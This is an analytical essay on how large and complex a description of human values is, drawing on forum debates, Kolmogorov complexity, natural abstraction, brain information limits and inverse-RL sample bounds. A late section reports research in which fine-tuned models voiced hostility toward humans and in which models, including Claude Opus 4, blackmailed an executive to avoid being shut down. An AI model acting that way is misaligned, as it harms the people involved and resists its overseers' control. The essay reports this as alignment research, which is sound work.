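So even if people can comprehend everything they value, the full description of their values could be long, either because single items take many bits to describe or because there are very many items. Q Home argues separately against the second possibility. If the things people value did not share a lot of structure, people could not reflect on their values as a whole, and those values would feel like an endless list of obscure rules that nobody could remember. This is weak evidence, because people could follow a long list of values the way they follow the rules of their language. English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds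 right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, and they follow a great many such rules without remembering any of them or feeling burdened.

### Delicious food and the meaning of "comprehend"

David Manheim (Davidmanheim on the forum) denied the opening premise, that people can only care about what they can comprehend. People have always wanted delicious food, although for nearly all of history they knew nothing about the chemistry of food or the brain. They pursued it without that understanding, by choosing the foods they liked, trying new ones and gradually developing cuisines.

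Q Home answers partly by defining "comprehend" as grasping how a thing behaves under normal circumstances, which does not require knowing why it exists or how it works inside. In this sense an ancient cook understood food quite well, because she knew that ripe fruit was sweet and that too much salt ruined a stew. If comprehending something required understanding the whole causal chain behind it, everything would be equally incomprehensible, and ranking things by how comprehensible they are would be useless.

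Q Home also separates three wishes that Manheim's example could involve. Someone may care about having certain taste experiences, about particular chemicals producing particular tastes, or about keeping the present connection between chemicals and tastes, whatever that is. Only the second wish requires knowing any chemistry. This is a good reply to the claim that ancient people must have valued something chemical. But it doesn't address what makes a taste experience good, which may be very complicated.

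Q Home concedes this, saying that judgements such as "this song is beautiful" depend on "inscrutable brain machinery" and that feelings may be orders of magnitude more complex than explicit reasoning. Manheim next argues that people can evaluate the samples they can reach without knowing anything about the rest. A cook who has tasted a thousand dishes can say which were good and make a decent guess about a slightly different one, but her guesses will get worse as the food becomes less like anything she has eaten. If comprehending food includes predicting what will taste good, the cook comprehends only a small part of what she values.

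Manheim insisted that people just run this machinery and explain their choices afterwards. Q Home suggested counting the machinery as part of people's ability to comprehend, in the same way that an oracle that solved certain problems would be part of its user's problem-solving ability even if the user couldn't see inside it. Q Home thought that by then they were arguing over definitions.

The definition matters, however, because Q Home says that the principle "logically can't be false", since people can't form preferences about things they cannot consider. If considering something means thinking about it, this isn't a logical truth and is probably false. Newborn babies prefer sweet liquids to plain water, presumably without thinking about sweetness. An adult may prefer one face to another because of a feature they have never noticed and couldn't describe.

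If comprehension instead includes every unconscious process by which a brain evaluates things, the premise is close to a logical truth, because a brain cannot respond to a difference that has no effect on it and that it cannot represent. But this version rules out very little that people could value. It gives no reason to expect the things they value to be continuous, smooth, slow or made of few parts, since a brain can evaluate things that are none of these. For example, someone may recognise a friend's laugh in a noisy room within a second, although the sound changes quickly and irregularly and combines many frequencies.

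Q Home's argument therefore needs two claims that are hard to reconcile: that people's ability to comprehend limits what they value, and that a few simple factors determine what they can comprehend. Counting unconscious evaluation as comprehension makes the first claim easier to defend but the second much less likely. Q Home calls this an important objection but argues that it is not fatal, because people remember exact experiences poorly, enjoy very different ones, have little control over them and cannot share anyone else's. An AI should therefore need to understand only a little of how this evaluation works to respect what people value now. That may be so, but it concerns how much an AI needs to know to avoid doing harm, not how complex those values are, since a film that someone half remembers can still have been good for complicated reasons.

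Q Home accepts that the principle would be false of some possible agents, which is another reason to doubt that it is a logical truth. A programmer could presumably build a machine that wanted every atom in a diamond to keep its exact position, even if the machine had no idea how to achieve this. According to Q Home, humans differ from such a machine because their intelligence and values developed gradually and they kept their older values. This claim about human history is plausible, but the evidence for it would have to come from psychology and anthropology, not from introspection alone.

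The principle is best understood as a generalisation with exceptions. People mostly care about things whose ordinary behaviour they can follow. The principle is least reliable for taste, beauty and other experiences, where people can recognise what they like far better than they can predict it.

### Friends and surprises

TsviBT, another commenter, objected that some values are about what people do not understand. Nobody fully comprehends a friend's mind, and a friend's capacity to surprise is part of the point of friendship. Fun likewise involves novelty, so a game that someone understands completely may stop being fun. On this view, human values are provisional because they refer to things that people are still learning about and may never finish learning about.

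Q Home replied that people who seem to care about something incomprehensible really care about its comprehensible properties. For example, a wish that nobody tamper with the random number generator is easy to understand, while a wish for it to produce a particular value at a particular moment would be hard to understand. Similarly, someone can want a friend to be alive, free and still themselves without understanding how the friend's mind works.

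A medical example makes the reply more persuasive. Q Home imagines a patient who knows nothing about how the body works. The doctor says that something the patient can't comprehend could kill them, or must be changed to keep them alive. The patient still understands everything that matters to them in these statements. If the doctor announces a plan to change something in the patient's body without having considered whether the change is necessary, the patient can tell that the doctor doesn't respect their wishes.

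The reply accurately describes what is in the patient's head, but it doesn't account for what fulfilling the patient's wish requires. "Keep me alive" is a simple request, but meeting it can require detailed knowledge of the liver. Similarly, most people want their friends to flourish, not merely to be free from interference, and what that requires may depend on facts about the friend that neither person knows. So even if people can only have wishes they can comprehend, those wishes can refer to things they cannot comprehend.

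TsviBT similarly objected that Q Home was describing only how people implement their values over short periods. An AI capable of endangering humanity would have to think new thoughts, so human values would need to keep their meaning when applied to ideas that no human has had. Q Home considered this too demanding a definition of "value" for the modest purpose of building an AI that accepts correction. Q Home may be right about that purpose. But two friends can change over decades and keep learning new things about each other, and most people would say that they valued the same friend throughout. It is therefore odd to say that they valued only the properties they could comprehend at any one time.

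### Technology and the choice of scale

Charlie Steiner doubted that humans and AI share a single scale of simplicity, and he also pointed out that technology changes what is easy. Pink paint seems simple because shops sell it. Someone starting with no technology would need mines, chemical plants and a supply chain to make it, and an AI in that position might find it easier to make people believe that their cars were pink. If simplicity is instead ranked by what is available at the time, the ranking will change whenever a new technology becomes cheap, and convincing holograms might come to count as a simple way to make a car pink.

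Q Home replied that something can take a lot of resources to produce and still be easy to comprehend. If paint is like that, people can let the AI use those resources. If making paint really were as hard to comprehend as manipulating minds, people should either not ask for it or make sure that the process could not affect anyone.

Q Home also argued from history that either technology has never deeply changed what people can comprehend and influence, or people have never used it that way for most of their fundamental values. Otherwise technology would have transformed those values, and life without it would seem to lack nearly everything worth having. Most people do not think that about the lives of their distant ancestors. The argument is reasonable for love and friendship, but less convincing for values that depend on a technology. Nobody could care about novels before there was writing,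 and a novelist might well regard a life without them as seriously impoverished. One could defend the argument by calling such values less fundamental, but then it depends heavily on what counts as fundamental.

Even if the scale stayed fixed, it might pick out the wrong things. In an earlier post, *Half-baked idea*, Q Home described a similar method in which an AI looks for variables with properties taken from ordinary human activity. A commenter worried that the AI might find those properties in atoms, quantum fields or individual cells, and conclude that people want to obey the laws of physics. Another noted that the relevant range of speeds is huge. Q Home answered that the range should cover only movements that people can perceive and react to. A person can send a message that travels at two-thirds of the speed of light, but types it at human speed. That limit would exclude light particles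 but not slow processes inside the body, such as cell growth, so the list of properties would need additions. As Steiner warned, while a measure remains informal, its supporters can easily read it in whatever way gives the intended answer.

### A formal version of the idea

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that the Kolmogorov structure function already provided the mathematics Q Home needed. Kolmogorov proposed it in the 1970s to separate pattern from noise in data. It uses a two-part description of the data. The first part describes a set of strings that contains the data and serves as a model of it. The second identifies the data within that set, which takes about log<sub>2</sub>|S| bits for a set S with |S| members.

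As Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, define it, the structure function of a string x is

h<sub>x</sub>(k) = min{log<sub>2</sub>|S| : x ∈ S, K(S) ≤ k}.

A person who can use at most k bits to describe a model chooses the smallest set that contains x and can be described within that limit. The function gives the number of further bits needed to pick x out of that set.

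Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, explain the idea with a biased coin. Suppose a coin lands heads twice as often as tails, and someone records a million tosses. A very short model is the set of all strings of a million bits, but picking the record out of that set takes a million bits. Adding about twenty bits to state the number of heads narrows the model to strings with exactly that many heads, and picking out the record then takes only about 918,000 bits. There is no more pattern to find after that, so each further bit added to the model just records the result of a particular toss and saves only one bit in picking out the record.

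Some models make the two parts together as short as any description of the data can be. The length of the shortest such model measures how much structure the data has. Semenov and colleagues quote Moshe Koppel, who called a similar quantity "sophistication". A string of zeros has little structure because there is little to describe, and a record of fair coin tosses has little because its description is nearly all noise. This measure seems close to what Q Home wants, because the million tosses have a long description, yet a person can grasp everything that matters about them in one sentence.

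Q Home thought that the structure function might provide a measure of complexity but doubted that it could match up objects in different models. For a long video of dogs, the function deals with programs that generate sets of videos. One of those programs might be a model of atomic physics, containing stable clouds of atoms that people would call dogs. The function gives the program's length and the size of the set, but it doesn't indicate which part of the program is a dog, which someone who cares about dogs needs to know.

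Gietelink Oldenziel replied that two codes can describe two sets that contain the same string, so the theory can relate one model to another. That is true, but the theory relates them only through the whole video. Two models can fit a video perfectly without anyone knowing which object in one corresponds to which object in the other, so Q Home's doubt seems justified.

Epstein (2024) gives an independent reason for doubt in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, arguing that the Kolmogorov structure function is almost useless for real data unless someone restricts the models. If we run all programs up to a certain length side by side and list their outputs in the order they appear, then for nearly any string, some large block of the list contains the string and has a very short description. That block counts as an excellent model because describing it and giving the string's place in it takes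 scarcely more bits than the string's shortest description. But the block reveals nothing about the string's content. By this measure, a video of dogs would have hardly any more structure than a record of coin tosses.

The exceptions are strings that contain a lot of information about which computer programs eventually stop. Epstein uses a postulate of Leonid Levin's to argue that such strings do not occur in nature. Readers can reject the postulate, but the exceptions still look like mathematical curiosities rather than data anyone would collect.

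Epstein concludes that separating pattern from noise requires strong limits on which models are allowed. Q Home reaches the same conclusion from the problem of matching objects, and wants to allow only programs whose internal structure resembles simple patterns in what people see and hear. Somebody still has to choose those limits, and for Q Home's purpose they would have to reflect what humans find easy to comprehend. The structure function can't supply that information because it is defined without reference to humans.

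### Whether other minds would use the same concepts

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more ambitious idea that might make Q Home's ranking unnecessary. It holds that a wide variety of minds will come to use "approximately the same high-level abstract objects/concepts" to think about the world. If this is true, an AI that learned to predict the world well would acquire concepts such as "tree" and "diamond" by itself, because they summarise what happens efficiently. People could then state their wishes in terms the AI already had.

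Q Home's principle is weaker because it concerns only humans. It implies that the things people care about have fairly simple definitions, even if no other kind of mind would use those definitions. "Objects that are easy to manipulate with the hand" may not be a natural category for every mind, but it could become one for an AI with a mechanical hand. In *Half-baked idea*, Q Home says that different minds need not converge on the same concepts.

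Some of the theory behind the stronger hypothesis is now precise. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them by different hidden quantities. They ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden quantity is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob happens to use. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas that has reached equilibrium. Either of two separate portions of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity that meets both conditions a natural latent.

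Bob's hidden quantity has to account for everything that the two portions have in common. That includes the temperature, because an observer can work it out from either portion, so Bob's quantity must determine the temperature too. The converse also holds. Bob might use the complete state of one portion as his hidden quantity, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if she could work out her quantity from either portion alone. Natural latents are therefore the only quantities that guarantee a translation under these assumptions. Wentworth and Lorell also show that approximate versions of the conditions give approximate translations.

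However, natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem doesn't determine which human concepts are natural latents. Temperature is an unusually good case. It is much less clear what the separate portions would be for friendship or fairness, or whether each would reveal the whole concept. The theorem also assumes both agents predict the same things and agree on how to divide up what they observe, which an AI and a human might not do.

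As evidence that minds do converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples. This would be impossible if babies had not already picked out most of the things that words might refer to. Researchers have also found representations of human concepts inside neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, and have merged separately trained networks. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence is largely the default.

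They also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in more similar ways, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. Researchers have argued about it throughout 2026. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and extends the claim to human brains.

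*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that greater width and depth can raise similarity scores even when the networks have nothing in common. A wider network represents each item with more numbers, which increases chance similarity on many measures. A deeper network has more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the best score for the deeper pair is likely to be higher by chance alone.

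To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that, for instance, one network's representation of a dog was paired with another's representation of a teapot. They repeated this many times to find what scores unrelated representations would get. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items that were close neighbours in one network still tended to be close neighbours in another, but the distances between them did not match. Chance has little effect on the neighbour measure. If there are 1,001 items and each has ten nearest neighbours, two unrelated networks will have about 1 per cent of those neighbours in common, however wide the networks are.

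This result is still in dispute. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that the correction for choosing the best-matching layers could have removed the overall convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures of local and overall similarity differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

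*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports results that fit the hypothesis less well. On one common similarity score, language models with random, untrained settings scored 0.864, while trained models scored only 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world. Trained models converged mainly in the stages that process the input, and most strongly on hard problems where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar representations don't justify inferring a single underlying reality, though it allows the more modest reading that different models may arrive at a shared statistical model of their data.

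The agreement about neighbours is evidence that networks trained on human pictures and writing group things in similar ways, but it is much weaker evidence about minds in general, because people produced this data and chose what to record. None of these measurements tests whether an AI shares a concept such as fairness closely enough for people to rely on it. As of late 2026, the natural abstraction hypothesis has a clear theory for certain special cases and some support for everyday categories, but researchers have not established it for the concepts that matter most to human values.

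Q Home's principle could be true even if that hypothesis is false, since people might care only about comprehensible things whether or not other minds divide up the world as they do. But then an AI would not pick out those things by itself. Q Home proposes an AI that forms its concepts in a special language, in which people could measure how hard each concept is to comprehend, but admits not knowing how to apply the idea directly to neural networks. TsviBT replied that designing such a language while keeping the AI useful is "almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem". Q Home more or less agreed, but said that the ranking at least describes the principle behind the language.

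## How large a description of human values could be

Q Home's ranking sorts things by how easily people can follow them, but it doesn't estimate the length of a full description of anyone's values. Facts about the brain supply some upper limits. Suppose somebody could record a person's brain completely and write a program that ran the recording and had the simulated person rate any outcome. The recording and the program together would describe what that person values, at least if the person's considered answers are a good guide to it. They would also contain irrelevant information, such as old telephone numbers and how to ride a bicycle, but the shortest description of the person's values could not be longer than the recording and the program combined.

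### What a brain can hold

The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and neuroscientists generally think that memories lie mostly in the strengths of these connections. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, allow five bits for each strength, which makes 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or about 60 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate, because most combinations of strengths would not make a working brain. But the figure leaves out which neurons each synapse joins, and in that respect it is too low. Picking out one neuron from 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, so a naive list of connections would raise the total to roughly 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. A more efficient list would need far fewer, since most neurons connect mainly to their neighbours.

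We can set a tighter limit by asking how the information got into the brain. Some of it came from the genome, which has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries two bits, which gives a total of about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. This is again generous, because many base pairs have nothing to do with the brain.

The rest came through the senses. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on about 10 bits a second. A skilled typist copies ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A champion at memorising playing cards studied a shuffled pack for 12.74 seconds. There are about 2<sup>226</sup> possible orders, so the champion took in nearly 18 bits a second. The activities in their survey range from about 5 to 50 bits a second. Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years,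 without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits.

| Source of the limit | Calculation | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> base pairs × 2 bits | 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 0.75 gigabytes |
| A century of experience | 3.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds × 10 bits | 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 4 gigabytes |
| Strengths of synapses | 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 5 bits | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 60 terabytes |

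On these figures, the genome and a lifetime's experience together come to less than 5 gigabytes, around a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold. If that is right, everything a person has learned, including what they value, would fit in that space.

The weak point is the rate of 10 bits a second. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. Pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to the count because it doesn't change the text. Yet people may value things for such details, like the roughness of a friend's voice. Even at 50 bits a second, the highest rate in the survey, the lifetime total would be only about 20 gigabytes. A bigger worry is that experience might shape the brain without the person noticing. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit over a billion bits a second. If all of that left a trace,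 the total over a century would exceed 10<sup>18</sup> bits, which is more than the synapses could store.

Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. This changed the wiring of their visual cortex, but only by about 2 bits. Lines that would normally have appeared at any angle within 180 degrees fell within about 40 degrees, and log<sub>2</sub>(180/40) is about 2. The calculation is sound, but the example is narrow. A child who learns to recognise hundreds of faces, voices and places has learned far more than a range of angles, mostly without trying. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has convincingly proposed how unconscious experience could bypass the limit. Their figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much people can deliberately take in, but a much less certain limit on how much they can absorb from their upbringing. Chance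 events during the brain's growth also affect its wiring, and neither the genome nor experience accounts for them.

All these figures are for one person. A century of experience for each of eight billion people would come to about 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits, though a joint description could be far shorter because people share most of their genes and much of their culture.

The slow rate also limits how quickly anyone could tell an AI what they value. Someone who dictated at 10 bits a second for eight hours every day would convey about 10<sup>8</sup> bits a year, and would need about 300 years to pass on a century's worth of experience. Wiring the brain to a computer might not help, since Zheng and Meister predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, would communicate through one at about the speed of a telephone call. An AI that learned a person's values from what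 that person told it would therefore have to know most of the relevant facts already.

### Few motives and many values

The genome is the smallest of these limits, which may suggest that human values are fairly simple. Gunnar Zarncke argues more carefully for a similar view in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*. He thinks that evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels, and that values are learnable only because of this. With few channels, a tiny genetic change can alter one kind of behaviour without affecting the rest. A mutation that strengthened hunger, for example, could make an animal eat more without changing how it treats its young.

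Suppose a diner's choice depends on a thousand facts about each dish, but the diner's brain compresses them into three numbers, for how filling, tasty and expensive the dish is. An observer who could work out those three numbers would only have to learn how much weight the diner gives to each. The compression would also lose information, so the diner might sometimes choose inconsistently. Zarncke suggests that the inconsistency of human values, which many writers on alignment treat as an obstacle, may be a side effect of the compression that makes those values learnable.

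Innate rewards could well be simple. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose model of the brain Zarncke draws on, thinks the part of the brain that produces them is equivalent to thousands of lines of code. Five thousand lines of forty characters would be 1.6 million bits, a tiny fraction of the genome.

But simple rewards don't imply simple values. A commenter on Zarncke's post pointed out that an AI trained with a simple measure of success can still learn complicated things from complicated data, and that a human brain can do the same. In symbols, if r is a person's innate rewards and rules of learning, e is their experience and v is the values they end up with, then

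K(v) ≤ K(r) + K(e) + c,

where the constant c covers the program that simulates the learning and combines the other two parts. A small K(r) puts no useful limit on K(v) when K(e) is large. For example, babies may be born with a simple disposition to love whoever looks after them. Describing the people that a particular woman loves, and what she loves about them, might still take a very long time.

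The same commenter doubted Zarncke's claim that narrow genetic channels limit the complexity of human values. The commenter argued that any good learning method has to prefer simple solutions, or it would get stuck among the countless complicated ones that fit its data, so human values would lean towards simplicity even without narrow channels. The commenter still didn't think human values were simple, only too small to "eat up all spare capacity in the human brain". The biological figures don't seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

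### How many demonstrations would be enough

Zarncke backs his argument with a calculation about learning from demonstrations, which uses a result from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). In that paper, Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine to learn a skill, such as driving, by watching an expert, without being told what the expert was trying to achieve. They assume that the reward in each situation is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The machine doesn't know the weights. It measures how often each feature occurs when the expert drives, then looks for a way of driving in which the features occur about as often. If it finds one, it will do almost as well as the expert whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to learn them.

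The machine can only estimate those averages from the demonstrations it sees. Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2k/δ),

where:

- **m** is the number of demonstrations, each of them a whole sequence of situations, such as one drive;
- **k** is the number of features;
- **γ** is the discount factor, which makes each step count for slightly less than the one before, so that γ = 0.9 means looking about 10 steps ahead and γ = 0.99 about 100;
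- **ε** is how far the machine's total reward may fall short of the expert's;
- **δ** is the permitted probability of failure.

Zarncke sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05 and compares 10 features with 1,000. With the shorter horizon, the formula gives 1.2 million demonstrations for 10 features and 212 million for 1,000. With the longer horizon, it gives 120 million and 21.2 billion. Using 10 features instead of 1,000 therefore cuts the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 177, which he rounds to 200. He writes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples.

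This conclusion mistakes an upper bound for a lower bound. Abbeel and Ng prove that 21.2 billion demonstrations are enough, but fewer might be enough too. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with 64 features and γ = 0.99. With Zarncke's other settings, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations for this case. Abbeel and Ng tried no more than 100,000, and the agent came close to the expert's performance with well under that number.

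The settings are also stricter than the 10 per cent tolerance Zarncke describes. Abbeel and Ng measure the shortfall ε in units of total reward, which has a maximum of 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. A shortfall of 0.1 is therefore 1 per cent of the maximum in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second. If the machine may lose 10 per cent of the maximum, ε(1 − γ) equals 0.1 for both values of γ, and the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000.

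Later work weakens the dependence on the number of features much further. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a similar guarantee in which k appears only inside the logarithm:

m ≥ 2 / (ε′²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2k/δ).

Here ε′ is at most a third of ε, and less if the machine makes other errors, such as planning imperfectly. The improvement comes from measuring errors differently. Abbeel and Ng require the whole list of k averages to be close to the expert's in straight-line distance. Small errors add up in that distance, so each average must be more accurate as the list grows, which adds the extra factor of k to their formula. But they assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The error in total reward then can't exceed the largest error in any single average, so it is enough to estimate each average about equally well. Syed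 and Schapire believe, after consulting Abbeel, that the same analysis applies to the original algorithm.

| Horizon | Features | Enough according to Abbeel and Ng | Enough according to Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 10 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1,000 | 212 million | 1.9 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 10 | 120 million | 108 million |
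| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 1,000 | 21.2 billion | 191 million |

The last column assumes that the machine makes no other errors. Syed and Schapire also assume that everyone knows whether each feature is good or bad. Dropping that assumption means listing each feature twice, once with each sign, which raises the last figure from 191 million to about 203 million. Going from 10 features to 1,000 less than doubles the number of demonstrations that suffice, so the calculation gives little support to the idea that values must be low-dimensional to be learnable.

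Both results also assume that somebody has already defined the features. Abbeel and Ng remark that a driver may really want "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but hard to express in terms of the positions and speeds of cars. Adding happiness as a feature would increase k by only one, however long its definition was.

### Preferences inside language models

Zarncke also cites experiments on language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that changing these numbers in a particular pattern, called a direction, can change what the text is about or how the model responds to it. If a few directions accounted for human preferences, this might look like the kind of bottleneck Zarncke has in mind.

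*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) looked for such directions in people's choices between pairs of answers. A model converted each answer to a list of 2,048 numbers, and the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's. They then applied principal component analysis to these differences, which finds the direction along which the data varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They used each direction as a separate scorer of answers. In the passage Zarncke quotes, the researchers looked at the first 100 of the 2,048 scorers and found that most of those that performed well came before the fortieth.

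Forty is much smaller than 2,048, but the people in such studies were choosing between a chatbot's replies, and a few qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, may determine most of those choices. Their preferences about how to bring up their children could depend on many more.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) compared a model from Meta's Llama family with a version further trained on human preferences. The model has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Copying internal activity from one version into the other, one layer at a time, showed that the middle layers caused most of the difference in behaviour, while the early and late ones had little effect. Within the middle layers, keeping four components of the difference, with about 15 per cent of its total variance, reproduced nearly all the effect of the training. The experiment covers one small model,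 so larger ones may work differently.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the code's supposed author did not mention. The examples had nothing to do with ethics in general, but when the researchers asked the trained model unrelated questions, about a fifth of its answers were clearly harmful or hostile, including statements that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security, so the apparent intention behind the code must have mattered.

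Other researchers then found that one direction, or a few, often controls the change. A commenter on Zarncke's post took this as evidence that values are low-dimensional. If a model trained on bad code learns to give bad medical advice, it seems to have a single general notion of badness. The commenter hoped that the effects of training a model to be good in many ways might spread just as widely.

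Another commenter objected that these directions rely on everything else the model has learned. A model probably also has one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single 16-bit number. Similarly, a direction for goodness shows where a thing falls on a scale the model already has, but doesn't contain the definition of that scale.

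The objection is right, and conditional description length makes it precise. In a model that uses lists of 2,048 numbers, writing down one direction at 16 bits a number takes about 33,000 bits, roughly two pages of plain text. That is an upper limit on how long a description of the model's idea of goodness needs to be for someone who already has the model. Anyone else would also need whatever parts of the model give the direction its meaning. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a little extra information can select values from what a model has already learned about people, but they provide very little evidence about how long a description of those values would be without the model.

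The size of the model's file gives a rough upper limit on the length of that longer description. The first commenter noted that a model with eight billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 gigabytes, or 6.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits. The part concerned with goodness must be smaller, because the file also holds grammar, geography and a great deal of computer code. Nobody has measured how much smaller, and doing so would be hard because knowledge of goodness depends on other knowledge, as knowing what is cruel depends on knowing what hurts.

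The 8-gigabyte file is close in size to the 5 gigabytes estimated for a person's genes and lifetime experience, but its size limits only the length of the model's approximation to human values. If that approximation is wrong in some cases, the file's size doesn't show how many more bits it would take to correct it. The first commenter guessed that fewer than ten factors might explain 95 per cent of the variation in how good people think various actions are. Even if that is true, the remaining 5 per cent could include very important actions that hardly anyone has considered.

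### Whether language models have answered the old worry

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had made part of the alignment problem easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected. They had thought it would be very hard to obtain a function that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could already judge ordinary outcomes about as well as most people. For example, it would give a sensible answer if asked whether it was acceptable to cure a disease by locking up every patient. Developers could therefore use the model as the function. Barnett did not claim that this solved alignment, because a powerful AI might still not act on such judgements.

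Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the original worry. Yudkowsky had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand what people want, because it would need to understand this to predict their behavior. He thinks the hard part is making the AI's preferences reflect human values, and that having those values in its model of the world helps only a little.

The thesis Yudkowsky defended survives, because no programmer wrote GPT-4's knowledge of human values by hand. OpenAI trained the model on human writing, which is a meta solution in Arbital's sense. But Barnett has a good case about how hard that solution would be. In Arbital's dialogue about worthwhile happiness, the user had to explain at length why nobody meant a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. Language models have been able to explain this themselves since at least 2023. Arbital also suggested that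 an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well might fail on a fourth, but models trained on human writing have generalised much better than that on familiar moral problems. It is harder to test whether their judgement would remain good for outcomes unlike any that people have written about, because people would have no agreed answers to compare it with.

Experiments from 2025 show that AI models can fail to act on their knowledge of what people value. Emergent misalignment is one example, since training on a few thousand flawed programs is unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of right and wrong. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In one scenario, emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models,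 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Some of the models described their actions as unethical in their written reasoning before taking them.

The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding the shutdown, so the percentage doesn't indicate how often models would behave like this in ordinary use. The result does support Yudkowsky's distinction. But Barnett is still right about the length of the description, because developers who already have a good language model don't need to supply billions of bits about human values, even if they don't know how to make the model act on what it has learned.

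### What it costs to reach agreement

Theorems about communication offer another way to estimate how much information alignment needs. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state the task is in, so they expect different scores. They exchange messages until, for each objective, the probability that any two agents' expected scores differ by more than ε is below a chosen limit.

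Nayebi proves that in the worst case the agents must exchange at least some fixed multiple of MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that "encoding 'all human values' is inherently intractable" and that developers should choose a small set of objectives instead.

The expression is not very large for modest numbers, though. With one person, one AI, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, it comes to about 27,000 bits. If the unknown multiple were 1, a person could convey that much in 45 minutes at 10 bits a second. A million objectives would take about a month of continuous talking. The task becomes hopeless only if the number of objectives is astronomical, or if billions of people all have to agree. Nayebi mentions the possibility of a separate objective for every state of the world, but values of that kind would have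 no structure, unlike human values.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that some objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, but human values may not be among them. Two agents who have read the same books start out agreeing about a lot. An AI still has to take in the information behind that agreement during training, but people have already written it down.

Nayebi obtains a stronger bound for agents who reach agreement in a particular way and change their minds gradually, so that no single bit of a message can shift their estimates by more than a fixed factor. These agents must exchange at least Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) bits, where D is the number of states the task can be in and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. This bound is more worrying because D doubles with each independent yes-or-no fact the task involves, so 20 facts give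 about a million possible states and 40 give about a trillion.

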